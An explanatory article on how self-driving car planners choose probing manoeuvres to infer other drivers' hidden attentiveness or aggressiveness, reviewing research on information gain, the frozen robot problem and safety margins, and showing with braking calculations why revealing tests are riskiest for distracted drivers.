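# Keeping an autonomous car safe while it tests how a human driver will react

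## What does it mean for a self-driving car to test a driver?

A self-driving car tests a driver by making a probe, a small manoeuvre that its planner (the software that picks the car's next movements) selects at least partly to see how the driver reacts. The standard example is a lane change. The car needs to move left, but a human driver is just behind it in the left lane, and the gap is too short unless that driver eases off. Some drivers would ease off, others would speed up to close the gap, and someone reading a phone might do nothing. The self-driving car can stay in its lane and watch, or it can probe by drifting a little towards the line, observing how the other car responds, and then either completing the lane change or moving back.

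### What the sensors cannot measure

Cameras, radar and laser sensors measure another car's position and speed, but not whether its driver is paying attention or how willing the driver is to let other cars in. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, call these hidden characteristics the driver's internal state, and point out that a self-driving car can only infer them from how the other car moves.

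A driver's internal state can be quite detailed. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) simulates a timid driver who wants to travel at about 100 km/h, keeps two seconds behind the car in front, and weighs other cars' convenience as heavily as their own when changing lanes. Its aggressive driver wants to travel at 140 km/h, keeps one second behind, and gives other cars' convenience no weight. Many other studies use only two labels, either attentive and distracted or cautious and aggressive. These pairs are not interchangeable, because a driver who fails to make room may have seen the car and refused, or may never have seen it. Misreading the second case is more dangerous.

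A self-driving car can estimate a driver's internal state passively or actively. In passive estimation, the car drives as it normally would and infers what it can from the surrounding traffic. In active estimation, it chooses an action to prompt a reaction, then observes that reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues at Berkeley developed the active method for driving. Their 2016 paper, *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, lists nudging into a lane, braking lightly in front of someone and inching into an intersection as typical probes.

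### Why watching can fail

Passive estimation is attractive because it imposes nothing on anyone, but if a driver never has a reason to yield, it provides no information about whether they would.

The simulated drivers in *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) are either cautious or aggressive. Both types cruise at the same desired speed until the self-driving car comes within a set distance ahead of them. The cautious driver then drops below the self-driving car's speed and opens a gap, while the aggressive driver goes faster and closes the gap ahead. Until the car comes that close, it cannot tell the two types apart, however long it observes them.

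Real drivers' visible behaviour gives some hints about how they will react. Someone who tailgates the car in front is perhaps less likely to let a stranger in. How much a car can learn by watching therefore depends on how closely drivers' visible habits track their hidden ones, and Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested this in simulation. Their car had to cross a four-lane freeway from the rightmost lane to the leftmost within a kilometre, and they ran 5,000 simulations for each setting of each planner. In one version the traits were perfectly correlated, so a fast driver was always also a close follower and an impolite one. Planners that only watched did almost as well as a planner given every driver's true internal state. When the traits were independent, watching left much more unknown, and a planner that took account of what it might still learn later in the drive did clearly better than those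 that only watched.

That result shows where passive estimation falls short, but it doesn't measure the value of probing because, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer note, the car in their scenario could reach its lane without sacrificing anything to gather information. They also identify a limitation of many passive planners, which update their estimates after every observation but plan each next move as if the remaining uncertainty were already gone or about to disappear. Because their calculations don't include the value of what a manoeuvre would reveal, these planners never give up progress to gain information.

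### The frozen robot problem

A self-driving car may wait when it cannot tell what another driver will do. Gadginmath, Nawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Active Probing with Multimodal Predictions for Motion Planning*, describe a merge in which the prediction software rates several futures for a neighbouring car as about equally likely. Braking until that driver's intention becomes clear can cause congestion and abrupt changes in speed, even though it looks like the safe choice. The intention may never become clear if the driver's behaviour depends on what the self-driving car does.

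The extreme case is called the frozen (or freezing) robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013), a thesis on robots moving among pedestrians, defines it as what happens when surroundings become so complex that the planner rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes pointless evasive movements, although a workable path usually exists.

Trautman argues that a robot fails to find a route through a group of people mainly because its planner has no model of cooperation. Uncertainty can also block every route if the predicted positions of each person spread out far enough. But even with perfect knowledge of each person's path, the robot still fails when people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder, because it treats those paths as fixed, although the people would have parted to let it through. Zhu and colleagues similarly observe that a self-driving car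 may never merge into dense traffic if its planner ignores how other vehicles would yield.

A planner needs some model of how drivers respond to the car before a probe makes sense, and that model alone will make the planner freeze less often. A probe can then reduce the remaining uncertainty about how a particular driver will respond.

Freezing also seldom means stopping completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the term "freezing" to milder overcaution, such as an autonomous car creeping across an intersection. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway simulations, one planner chose actions as if it could learn nothing new about any driver. It achieved a high level of safety, but it did not reach the target lane in more than 80% of runs at any setting.

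The Week's *Google's driverless cars follow all traffic rules perfectly* quotes a New York Times account of a Google test car that could not get through a four-way stop in 2009. The car kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, but they kept inching forward. A Carnegie Mellon test car had the same difficulty in 2014, according to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015). It had about 140 metres to cross three lanes of a highway near the Pentagon and no way to judge whether drivers would make room, so the human minder took over.

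More recent cars are far more capable, but excessive caution still accounts for a noticeable share of their problems. When a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes requested a confirmation check first. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the backlog of requests added to the congestion. The checks were a company protocol, so the cars were waiting for certainty in general rather than misreading a driver. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026. Other road users caused most of them. When the Waymo had made a mistake, it had almost always been too cautious, typically by stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

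Companies have mostly responded by making the cars bolder. As early as 2014, a Google engineer said in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential* (Johnson, 2014) that other drivers constantly take advantage of a car that always yields, so Google's cars inched forward firmly when their turn came at a four-way stop. A Waymo manager used the phrase "confidently assertive" in the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Assertiveness differs from probing, though the two can look identical to other drivers. An assertive car can push forward on a fixed rule and compute nothing from the other driver's reaction. It is probing only if the reaction changes its estimate of the driver and that estimate can change what the car does next.

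### Belief and information gain

The estimate of the driver's internal state is called a belief, meaning the probability that the planner assigns to each possible state. If the only possible states are attentive and distracted, and the car starts with no information about which applies, the belief is 50% attentive and 50% distracted.

The planner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the driver's internal state after each reaction. It multiplies the old probability of each state by the chance that a driver in that state would react that way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the planner starts out considering the driver equally likely to be attentive or distracted, and that attentive drivers brake after a nudge 90% of the time and distracted drivers 20% of the time (invented figures). If the car nudges and the driver brakes, the attentive product is 0.5 ×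 0.9 = 0.45 and the distracted product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The new probability of "attentive" is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 82%.

To compare one probe with another, a planner needs a single number for how unsure a belief is. The usual choice is entropy. For a belief that gives probability b to each state, the entropy is

H = −Σ b ln b,

where the sum runs over all the states. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. A fifty-fifty belief has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the most that two states allow, and a belief that is certain of one state has an entropy of zero. After the braking, entropy stands at 0.47 nats. The fall of 0.22 nats is the information gain.

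The car could not have known in advance that the driver would brake, so a planner has to weigh both outcomes:

| Reaction to the nudge | Chance of seeing it | Belief in "attentive" afterwards | Entropy afterwards | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 55% | 82% | 0.47 nats | 0.22 nats |
| Driver does not brake | 45% | 11% | 0.35 nats | 0.34 nats |

Averaged over the two reactions, the nudge yields about 0.28 nats of information. A planner can use this expected gain to rank candidate probes before trying any of them. The expected gain is never negative, although the gain from a single reaction can be. For example, if the driver who braked at the first nudge ignores a second one, the estimated probability that the driver is attentive drops from 82% to 36%, and entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.65 nats because the estimate is now rightly less certain.

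The same arithmetic shows why the car can learn nothing from watching a driver. Suppose the car stays in its lane, and attentive and distracted drivers are equally likely to carry on as before. Both products then shrink by the same factor, so rescaling restores the original belief and the gain is zero. A probe is useful only if different types of driver respond to it differently.

Entropy measures how confident a belief is, not whether it is correct. Suppose the planner assumes that distracted drivers brake 20% of the time after a nudge, but they actually brake 60% of the time. When the driver brakes, the planner computes an 82% chance that the driver is attentive, though the correct figure is 60%, and it records the same information gain as if its assumption were right. Entropy also ignores the stakes. A belief of 82% leaves nearly one chance in five that the driver is distracted, and entropy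 can't determine whether that is good enough to pull across in front of them.

### Penalties, constraints and margins

Something else in the planner has to settle it, and designers have two basic ways of writing the rule.

A soft penalty lowers a plan's score by a finite amount for coming close to a collision. The planner combines this penalty with other goals, such as progress and comfort, so a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh it. A hard constraint is a condition that every plan must meet. The planner discards any plan that breaks it before comparing the rest, however good that plan is in other respects.

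Sunberg and Kochenderfer use both penalties and hard limits in the same planner. The planner earns one point for reaching the target lane in time and loses points for each time step in which any car brakes hard (more than 4 metres per second squared) or drops below 15 metres per second. They vary this penalty between half a point and eight points per step. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a lane change that forces one driver to brake hard for one step still has a positive total score when the penalty is half a point, but a negative one when it is eight. Whatever the penalty, the planner removes every lane change that would lead to a crash. It also calculates the greatest acceleration from which the car could still stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked to the physical limit, and removes every action that exceeds it.

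A safety margin is the distance or time that a car keeps in reserve beyond what it needs to avoid contact. Whatever the size of the margin, a designer can enforce it as a hard constraint or a soft penalty. Zhu and colleagues require the two cars to be separated at every moment, either lengthwise or sideways, by at least the size of the vehicles plus a buffer. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, state their safety condition as a constraint, but they include a slack variable that lets a plan fall short of the condition and penalizes the shortfall, which in effect makes the condition a soft penalty.

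Both forms have problems. With a soft penalty, a large enough reward might still outweigh the penalty for a near miss. A hard constraint with a generous fixed margin can bring back the frozen robot problem, and Wang and colleagues warn that fixed margins may deadlock a car even when its predictions improve. A hard constraint also can't guarantee that no crash will happen because, as Sunberg and Kochenderfer observe, another driver who is determined to collide can often force a crash.

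For a car that only watches, the choice between these rules affects how close it may come to others on the way to its destination. A car that probes has another reason to come close, because doing so reveals how drivers react. Should safety be a penalty that other rewards can outweigh, or a condition the car must meet regardless of those rewards? How much margin should the car keep while it deliberately provokes reactions?

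## How does the car choose a revealing manoeuvre, and does it work?

A planner needs a way to find probes before anyone can decide how safety should limit them. Sadigh and colleagues introduced a method for finding them in driving in 2016, and later planners share much of its structure but replace some components.

At every time step, the car took a candidate plan for the next few seconds and predicted how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would each react to it. It then calculated how each reaction would change its estimate of whether the driver was attentive, and searched for the plan that would leave the least uncertainty on average. It carried out the first step of that plan, observed the driver, updated its estimate and planned again. Engineers use the term model predictive control (MPC) for planning several steps ahead, carrying out only the first and then replanning.

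In principle, a car could probe sensibly without any special reward for information. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical description of a decision in which part of the situation is hidden. A car following its exact solution would probe whenever the knowledge gained was worth the disruption to the journey. Finding that solution takes far too much computation for a car with continuous steering and acceleration. Earlier planners mostly avoided the problem by learning about drivers through passive observation. Sadigh and colleagues instead made learning an explicit objective.

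### A driver model for each internal state

The 2016 method treats a driver as maximising their own reward. This reward combines several features of the drive, each weighted by how much it matters to the driver: keeping within the limits of steering and acceleration, staying on the road and near the middle of the lane, travelling at a suitable speed, and keeping clear of other cars. Sadigh and colleagues learned the weights from people driving in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed fixed routes. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would best explain a person's behaviour.

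This produced one generic driver. To get two, the researchers put a high weight on collision avoidance for the attentive driver and a lower weight for the distracted one. The second model therefore only approximates distraction. It describes a driver who notices the other car at once but cares less about crashing, whereas someone reading a phone still cares about crashing but notices the car late and may then brake hard. A real phone user and the modelled driver behave alike for a second or two, since neither makes room, but a planner that relied on the model for longer could misjudge how a phone user reacts after looking up.

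The planner also has to predict how each driver will respond to a plan that the car has not yet carried out. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) explains that her group assumed the driver takes the car's plan as fixed and chooses the best response to it. In effect, the modelled driver knows in advance what the car will do over the next few seconds. A planner could instead treat the interaction as a game in which the car and the driver react to each other, but solving the game takes too much computation, there are usually several solutions, and people do not make everyday decisions that way.

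Dragan also explains that a belief covering every combination of weights in a driver's reward would be unmanageable, because each weight can take any value. The group therefore sorted drivers into a few styles and kept a probability for each.

### From a candidate plan to an expected entropy

Real drivers do not always choose the best response, so the belief update needs a probability for every possible reaction. The 2016 method makes a reaction exponentially less likely the less reward it brings the driver:

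P(reaction | plan, internal state) ∝ exp(driver's reward).

Bayes' rule then updates the belief. At each step, the planner's reward for information is the information gain, which is the drop in the belief's entropy. Over a whole plan, these gains add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. The starting entropy is the same for every plan, so the most informative plan is the one with the lowest expected final entropy.

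A small invented example shows how this favours some manoeuvres over others. Suppose the car drifts d metres towards a neighbour's lane and the neighbour brakes at a metres per second squared. The neighbour's reward is

w·d·a − a²/2,

where the first term is the benefit of making room, which grows as the car comes closer, and the second is the discomfort of braking. The weight on collision avoidance, w, is 3 for an attentive driver and 1 for a distracted one. The reward is highest when a = w·d, so the attentive driver brakes three times as hard. Like the 2016 planner, the calculation below considers only the best response of each type. It starts from a fifty-fifty belief.

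| Drift towards the lane | Attentive driver's braking | Distracted driver's braking | Expected final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 0.69 nats |
| 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 0.66 nats |
| 1.0 m | 3.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 0.37 nats |
| 1.5 m | 4.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 0.06 nats |

A wider drift makes the two predicted reactions differ more and leaves less doubt afterwards. A planner designed only to reduce entropy would therefore choose the widest drift available. The 2016 planner also took into account its ordinary task reward, which included avoiding collisions. The researchers set the weight on this reward by experiment.

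### How the search uses the driver's reaction

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so the planner cannot try every plan. It starts from one plan, calculates how a slight change to each control would affect the final entropy (the gradient), and adjusts the plan in the direction that improves the result. An off-the-shelf optimiser, L-BFGS, repeats this until the plan stops improving.

The entropy gradient is hard to calculate because the car's controls affect the entropy largely through the human driver. A change in the car's steering changes the driver's best response, which changes the belief and so the entropy. The planner therefore has to work out how much the best response shifts when the car's plan shifts. There is no ready formula for that response, because it is the result of an optimisation.

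Sadigh and colleagues got round this by using what is true at any maximum. At the driver's best response, the slope of the driver's reward is zero, like the ground at the top of a hill. If the car changes its plan a little, the top of the hill moves, and the old response now sits on a slight slope. The driver's new best response is wherever the slope is zero again. How far away that is depends on how strongly the car's change tilts the slope and on how sharply the hill curves. In symbols, with R for the driver's reward, u_H for the driver's controls and u_R for the car's,

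change in best response = −(∂²R/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · (∂²R/∂u_H∂u_R) · change in the car's plan.

In the invented example, ten more centimetres of drift add 0.3 m/s² to the attentive driver's braking and 0.1 m/s² to the distracted driver's. The planner does this calculation for each driver type and averages the resulting gradients, weighted by its current belief. It can then identify which small changes to its plan would make the two reactions differ more.

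This kind of search tests only small changes to the current plan. In the table, the first half metre of drift lowers the expected entropy by 0.03 nats, while the next half metre lowers it by 0.30. The slope at zero drift is zero, so if entropy were the only objective, a search that started with the car staying in its lane would leave it there, even though drifting a metre would be much more informative. Dragan says that escaping such poor local solutions becomes harder as models of people grow more complex. The 2016 optimisation ran close to real time, but that was still slower than the researchers wanted.

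### Three probes in simulation

The researchers tested the planner in three scenes without programming any of its manoeuvres. They compared it with a passive planner that used the same belief update but had no reward for information.

On a highway with a human driver in the next lane, the passive car stayed where it was, while the probing car nudged into the driver's lane. An attentive driver moved clear, by slowing down if timid or speeding up if aggressive, while a distracted driver kept the same speed and came closer. In another highway scene, the probing car slowed down in front of the human driver. An attentive driver would slow down too, while a distracted one would struggle to keep a safe distance. At an intersection, the passive car waited and learned little, while the probing car inched forward to see whether the other driver would slow down.

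In every scene, the probing car ended up with a more accurate belief about the driver than the passive car, which sometimes classed distracted drivers as attentive or attentive ones as distracted. However, the test was easy because the simulated drivers exactly followed the planner's own models of attentive and distracted drivers.

### Eight drivers and a phone game

The same paper reports a trial with people, which was a harder test of those models. Sadigh and colleagues recruited eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, two women and six men, each with at least two years' experience. The participants drove through the same three scenes in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers asked them to watch the road and avoid collisions in the attentive condition, and to play a game on a mobile phone in the distracted condition. Every participant met both planners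 in both conditions, in a balanced order, so differences between people could not be mistaken for differences between the planners.

The car assigned an average probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was playing the game, so its belief followed the driver's real state, though far from perfectly. These averages combine drives with the probing planner and drives with the passive one, so they don't measure how well probing works. They also include the start of each drive, when the car had little evidence about the driver. The evidence for probing is that the probing car assigned a higher probability to "attentive" than the passive car did when the driver was attentive, and a lower one when the driver was distracted.

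When the car nudged over or braked, attentive participants kept farther from it than distracted ones did. At the intersection, attentive participants tended to slow down and hold back when the car inched forward. With the passive car, attentive and distracted drives were much harder to tell apart.

The car also changed its behaviour as it learned. After nudging towards a distracted driver's lane, it moved back into its own. It braked less sharply in front of distracted drivers than in front of attentive ones. At the intersection it stopped for a distracted driver and even reversed to make space. These retreats came from the task reward, which penalised staying close to someone who was unlikely to react. The reward for information does not explain them because it does not take danger into account.

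Eight people are enough to show that real drivers can react to these probes roughly as the models predict, and that the reactions carry information a passive car would miss, but not how often a car would misread someone. Even if the car had classified all eight correctly, a method that misreads 30% of drivers would do the same about one time in 17. The paper reports F values of 3,080 and 1,445, which are so large for eight people that they suggest the analysis treated many moments of each drive as separate observations. Successive moments are closely related, so the statistics probably overstate the evidence.

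The participants were also young and faced no physical danger. The researchers had told them whether to pay attention, whereas distraction on the road comes and goes, often within seconds. The planner could choose between only two explanations, so it might classify an alert driver who refused to yield as distracted.

### What the 2016 method assumed about drivers

The planner assumes a driver's internal state stays fixed throughout the encounter. Sadigh and colleagues pointed out that a probe might change that state, for example by making a defensive driver more aggressive, and they had not tested whether people would accept being probed. Dragan raises a related problem with the belief update: people may behave differently when they know a robot is trying to learn about them. A driver who recognises the nudge as a test could close the gap to discourage it, and the car would record a reaction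 that the driver would not have shown to a human.

Chinchali, Livingston and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-objective optimal control for proactive decision making with temporal logic models*, criticised the 2016 scheme for assuming a static driving style and choosing probes without safety constraints. Their driver models replace the reward function with rules of the form "if the car does this, the driver will do that within so many seconds". For instance, a cautious driver might slow down soon after the car accelerates alongside, while an aggressive one would not. These rules reduce a long record of positions and speeds to a short summary, so planning takes less computation. The car can choose the probe whose predicted responses differ most between the models. The group took some of the rules' settings from recordings of real traffic, but tested the resulting strategies in simulation.

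Another gap in the 2016 study was that it measured the car's belief but not whether a more accurate belief improved the car's driving. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) addressed this in a longer journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. They examined how probing affected the car's own reward and reported that it improved efficiency as well as estimation. They also showed how the manoeuvres adapt to the cars' starting positions, and extended the method from estimating a driver's style to estimating their intentions.

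### Rewarding a change in belief

A planner that tries to reduce entropy can score an informative reaction as a loss. When the driver in the earlier example ignored the second nudge, the car learned something important, but entropy rose.

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, instead had the car choose the actions that it expected to change its current belief the most, whether or not the new belief was more certain. They measured this change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, also called the information radius. The planner averages the old and new beliefs, measures how far each lies from that average, and takes the mean of the two distances. The result is zero only when the beliefs are identical. The earlier example's drop from 82% to 36% gives a divergence of about 0.11 nats.

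The two goals are more similar than this single reaction suggests, because a planner ranks probes by their expected results. When calculated exactly, the expected fall in entropy equals the expected value of another standard measure of how far the belief moves. Both methods also weight the possible reactions by the current belief, so a car that is almost certain of the wrong answer will give little weight to the reactions that could correct it.

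Wang, Lyu and Dolan tested the method on a simulated driver whose desired speed was known to be 25 metres per second. The driver followed the self-driving car along a two-lane highway, starting 100 metres behind, with both cars at 20 metres per second. The self-driving car began with 30 equally likely candidates for the driver's desired speed and alternated between five seconds of watching and five seconds of probing. After 50 seconds, its most likely value was 23.56 metres per second, while a car that only watched settled on 19.86.

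Under passive observation, a driver stuck behind a car doing 20 looks like one who wants to do 20, and watching longer only makes this wrong conclusion seem more certain. Probing reduced the error from about 21% to about 6%.

The improved estimate also led the car to help the driver, which it would not have done with the passive estimate. The researchers had programmed it to help any driver whose desired speed was above 23 metres per second, by slowing down in front of them until they moved to the faster lane. The driver's speed then rose by 20%. But the improved estimate only just passed the threshold. The candidate speeds seem to be about 1.2 metres per second apart, so if the car had settled on the next one down, it would not have helped.

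A second simulation estimated the following distance a simulated driver wanted at 20 metres per second. Probing gave an estimate of 48 metres after 70 seconds, while passive watching gave 109 metres. The paper compares these figures with an average of 42 metres for real cars on a California highway. However, the simulated driver was set to keep a gap of two metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel, which is 32 metres at a steady 20 metres per second. On that basis, the probing estimate was 50% too high, though much closer than the passive one.

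The simulated driver followed the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that differs from the model inside the planner. That makes the test somewhat harder than the 2016 simulations, in which the two models were identical. But no people took part, and the simulated driver's preferences never changed. Because the only comparison was with passive watching, the results support probing over watching but cannot show that the information radius finds better probes than entropy does.

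### Newer planners and generative predictions

*Pride and Prejudice* (2026), which studies how drivers communicate through their movements, still uses information gain. During a lane change, it maximises the information that another car's reaction gives about its driver's preferences. The 2016 planner predicted a single best response for each type of driver, but a driver who intends to yield might slow gradually or brake suddenly. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) gives each of these ways of yielding its own probability, then combines them to estimate the driver's intention, so an unexpected style of braking need not look like a refusal to yield. Instead of using fixed five-second turns, the 2026 planner by Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu seeks information while the driver's type is unclear and moves on to the task as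 further reactions become less informative.

In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) remove both the list of driver types and the separate reward for information. They predict traffic with SMART, a generative model trained on recorded driving. It generates all the cars' movements step by step, much as a language model generates text.

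The planner creates many random variations on the car's current plan and groups similar ones together. For each group, SMART generates several possible futures for the surrounding cars, assuming the self-driving car follows that group's plan. The planner then scores each plan for progress, speed and the risk of collision across those futures. It combines the plans into one, giving the best-scoring plans the most weight. The car carries out the first step of the combined plan, and the process starts again.

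Probing can emerge from this without an explicit reward for it. If the car hangs back, the neighbour may yield in some predicted futures and not in others. The possible positions of the neighbour's car then cover a lot of road, so merging looks risky. If the car moves over assertively, the neighbour may make room in most predicted futures, which lowers the estimated risk and improves the plan's score. Once the real driver reacts, SMART adds that reaction to the history it uses for its next predictions.

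This gives the car a weaker reason to probe than the 2016 method does. The score rewards a plan for making the driver's behaviour predictable and safe, but it does not directly reward finding out that a driver will refuse to yield, which can be just as useful to know. Each candidate is also a fixed sequence of movements, so its score doesn't include what the car could do differently after seeing the reaction. The resulting manoeuvre may look the same as one from the 2016 method, but the car may have chosen it for reasons other than gaining information.

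Mustafa and colleagues tested the planner in the nuPlan driving simulator, with other drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative. They built four simpler planners from the same components and report 20 runs of each planner in each scenario.

| Planner | Merges completed, adjacent lane | Collisions, on-ramp | Collisions, left turn | Deadlocks, left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 75% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
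| Predictions ignore the car's plans | 37.5% | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Predictions use only the previous plan | 56.25% | 25% | 5% | 10% |
| One predicted future per driver | 62.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Likelihoods of the futures stay fixed | 56.25% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

The planner that ignored the car's influence on other drivers completed only half as many adjacent-lane merges as the full planner, which fits the earlier explanation of the frozen robot problem. The on-ramp tests showed the opposite danger, because planners that accounted for other drivers' responses but handled the uncertainty badly too readily predicted that an approaching driver would yield. They crashed more often than the planner that ignored the car's influence.

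The last row gives the most direct comparison for probing. That planner also predicted several reactions to each plan, but it kept their probabilities fixed along the plan, so no manoeuvre could make the driver's intention clearer. It had three on-ramp collisions and six left-turn deadlocks, while the full planner had no on-ramp collisions and one left-turn deadlock. The full planner did better in all three scenarios, but the numbers are small. A planner that crashed in one on-ramp merge out of ten would still complete 20 runs without a collision about 12% of the time. The merge percentages also fit 16 runs rather than 20, which would make the full planner's lead over its closest rival only two merges.

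## Why is a revealing manoeuvre often a risky one?

A probe relies on different kinds of driver reacting differently, and in dense traffic the most important difference is whether a driver will act in time to avoid a crash. To test this, the car has to do something the other driver must respond to, such as nudging over, braking or inching out. An attentive driver makes room, but one looking at a phone does not, and the gap keeps shrinking. The test is therefore riskiest with the inattentive drivers it is meant to detect.

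The 2016 planner had this problem because it modelled distracted drivers as giving less weight to avoiding collisions, which, as Sadigh and colleagues note, made them more likely to hit other cars. A planner rewarded for telling distracted drivers from attentive ones will look for situations where that weight changes what the driver does. The weight makes almost no difference far from other traffic, so the search leads towards close encounters.

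### A braking test in numbers

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), 20 metres apart. The front car tests the driver behind by slowing down by D = 6 m/s, braking at a = 3 m/s², and then holds its new speed of 14 m/s. The follower continues at 20 m/s for a reaction time of t seconds, then brakes at b = 4 m/s² until the speeds match. The gap shrinks by

D·t + D²/(2b) − D²/(2a).

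If the front car dropped to its new speed instantly, the follower would close in by D·t while reacting and by another D²/(2b) while braking. Because the front car actually slows gradually, the gap shrinks by D²/(2a) less than this total.

With a reaction time of one second, the follower loses 6 + 4.5 − 6 = 4.5 metres. With three seconds, it loses 18 + 4.5 − 6 = 16.5 metres. The front car can use this 12-metre difference to identify which kind of driver is behind it. The difference equals D multiplied by the difference in reaction time, because the two braking terms are the same for both drivers.

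| Speed drop, D | Gap lost with a 1 s reaction | Gap lost with a 3 s reaction | Signal | Slow driver's remaining gap, from 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.8 m | 5.8 m | 4 m | 14.2 m |
| 4 m/s | 3.3 m | 11.3 m | 8 m | 8.7 m |
| 6 m/s | 4.5 m | 16.5 m | 12 m | 3.5 m |
| 8 m/s | 5.3 m | 21.3 m | 16 m | Collision |

The danger increases with the signal. Raising the speed drop from 2 to 6 m/s triples the signal, but the slow driver loses another 10.7 metres, while the attentive driver loses only another 2.7. The slow driver's loss always equals the attentive driver's loss plus the signal, so in this example the slow driver must lose more than 12 metres to produce a 12-metre signal.

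The starting gap determines whether a slow reaction causes a collision. From 15 metres, the 6 m/s test leaves the attentive driver 10.5 metres, while the slow driver hits the front car at a relative speed of about 3.5 m/s (12 km/h). A designer can also use the gap to calculate the largest speed drop the car may use.

### How slow are distracted drivers?

One second is a reasonable braking reaction time for an attentive driver. According to *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, experts who reconstruct accidents use values of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds.

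The evidence for three seconds is weaker. Claims Journal (2012) reports a Texas Transportation Institute study in which drivers reacted within one to two seconds normally and within three to four while texting. They drove a real car on a test track, but Automotive Fleet's *Reaction time twice as slow when texting according to new study* explains that they responded to a flashing light. Missing a light has no consequences, and a light does not grow larger in the driver's view as a braking car does.

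A newer simulator study seems to support the same figure, but it does not establish that texting drivers reacted more slowly. In *Analysis of the distraction impact on driving performance across driving styles*, Faqani, Nassiri and colleagues (2025) had 40 people follow a car that eventually forced them to brake. They measured how long each driver took to reach the place where the car ahead had started braking. The median rose from 2.16 seconds without a phone to 3.57 seconds while texting, but it would also rise if texting drivers followed from farther back.

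Recordings from real roads show a much smaller difference. Gao (2016), in *Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data to Investigate the Impact of Driver Distraction*, examined 108 rear-end events on American freeways and measured the time from the leader's brake lights to the follower's first braking. It averaged 1.67 seconds for the 45 drivers who were driving normally and 2.19 seconds for the 63 who had been doing something else. Some of the second group had stopped doing it before the leader braked, which probably reduces the difference.

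With these averages, the 6 m/s test would produce a signal of about 3 metres instead of 12. Variation among drivers is a bigger problem, because reaction times within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.3 seconds, or nearly 8 metres of lost gap at 6 m/s. If the times were normally distributed with these averages and that spread, and both types of driver were equally common, the best single cut-off would classify only about 58% of drivers correctly.

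Some experiments find even smaller effects. *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* reports average emergency braking times of 0.94 seconds normally and 1.05 seconds with a visual distraction. In *A Comparative Study of Accident Risk Related to Speech-Based and Handheld Texting*, handheld texting added 0.09 to 0.15 seconds when the car ahead braked suddenly. So the three-second driver is better thought of as someone who looks away at the wrong moment than as a typical phone user. A safe test still has to allow for that driver, because there is no way to know in advance who is behind the car.

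Such drivers may also have less room than the example assumes. In free-flowing traffic, people handled their phones more the further they exceeded the speed limit, according to IIHS's *Drivers use their cellphones more when speeding, telematics data show* (2026). If the slow-reacting driver approaches at 22 m/s instead of 20, the 6 m/s test needs a gap of 26 metres, so the 20-metre gap that was just enough before ends in a collision.

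### Why gentle tests can fail

Assuming that drivers have a fixed reaction time also makes gentle tests look more useful than they are. Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, studied recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes and found that drivers mainly responded to looming, the rate at which the vehicle ahead grows in their view relative to its size. Looming is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap. Drivers typically braked within a second of it reaching 0.2 per second, when they were about five seconds from impact.

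Drivers who looked back at the road after looming had passed that level braked an average of 0.42 seconds after looking back. Those who looked back earlier often watched the road for several seconds before reacting. The recordings contain only crashes and near-crashes, so they leave out people who braked early enough to avoid trouble. They still suggest that an attentive driver may see no reason to respond to a mild change.

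A more urgent test makes attentive drivers react sooner and at more similar times, so a late reaction stands out, but it also leaves less time for a driver who is looking away. In the braking example, the 6 m/s test reaches Markkula's threshold about 1.2 seconds after the front car starts to slow. The 2 m/s test would take more than five seconds if the follower did nothing. Unless the brake lights prompted an earlier reaction, an attentive driver could take as long to respond to the gentler test as a distracted driver, and the 4-metre signal in the table would disappear.

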